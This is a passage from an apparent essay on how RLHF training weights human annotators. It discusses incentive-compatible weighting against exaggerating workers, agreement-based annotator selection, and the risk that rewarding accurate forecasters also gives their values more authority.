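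Workers who want more influence might exaggerate. Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. They prove that their weighting makes honest reports the best strategy. They also prove that the platform's total loss compared with following the most accurate worker grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. If the platform uses the median report instead, the average loss does not tend to zero, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate worker. The median plays the opposite role in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, where annotators want different things and no one's weights are the correct ones.

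Another approach rates annotators by whether they agree with a judgment the developer already trusts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users replies from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to labels from users who tend to prefer the better model's replies. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the developers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments when choosing annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites this as an example of annotators extending the designers' judgment, and contrasts that role with supplying evidence and with having authority over the result. Accuracy seems a good reason to give more weight to people who supply evidence, but a weaker reason to give more authority to people who represent what they or others want.

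Hao and Duan avoid this difficulty because their prompts have correct answers, so giving a worker more weight gives that worker more say over a question of fact. None of the training methods discussed so far deliberately gives an annotator's values more weight because the annotator's forecasts came true, but a developer could do so by accident. Suppose a platform gave Ann's later labels more weight than Bob's because house prices had risen. Those labels would reflect her interests as a homeowner as well as her forecasts, so her interests would also gain weight, as if she had won a bet that neither annotator had agreed to make.
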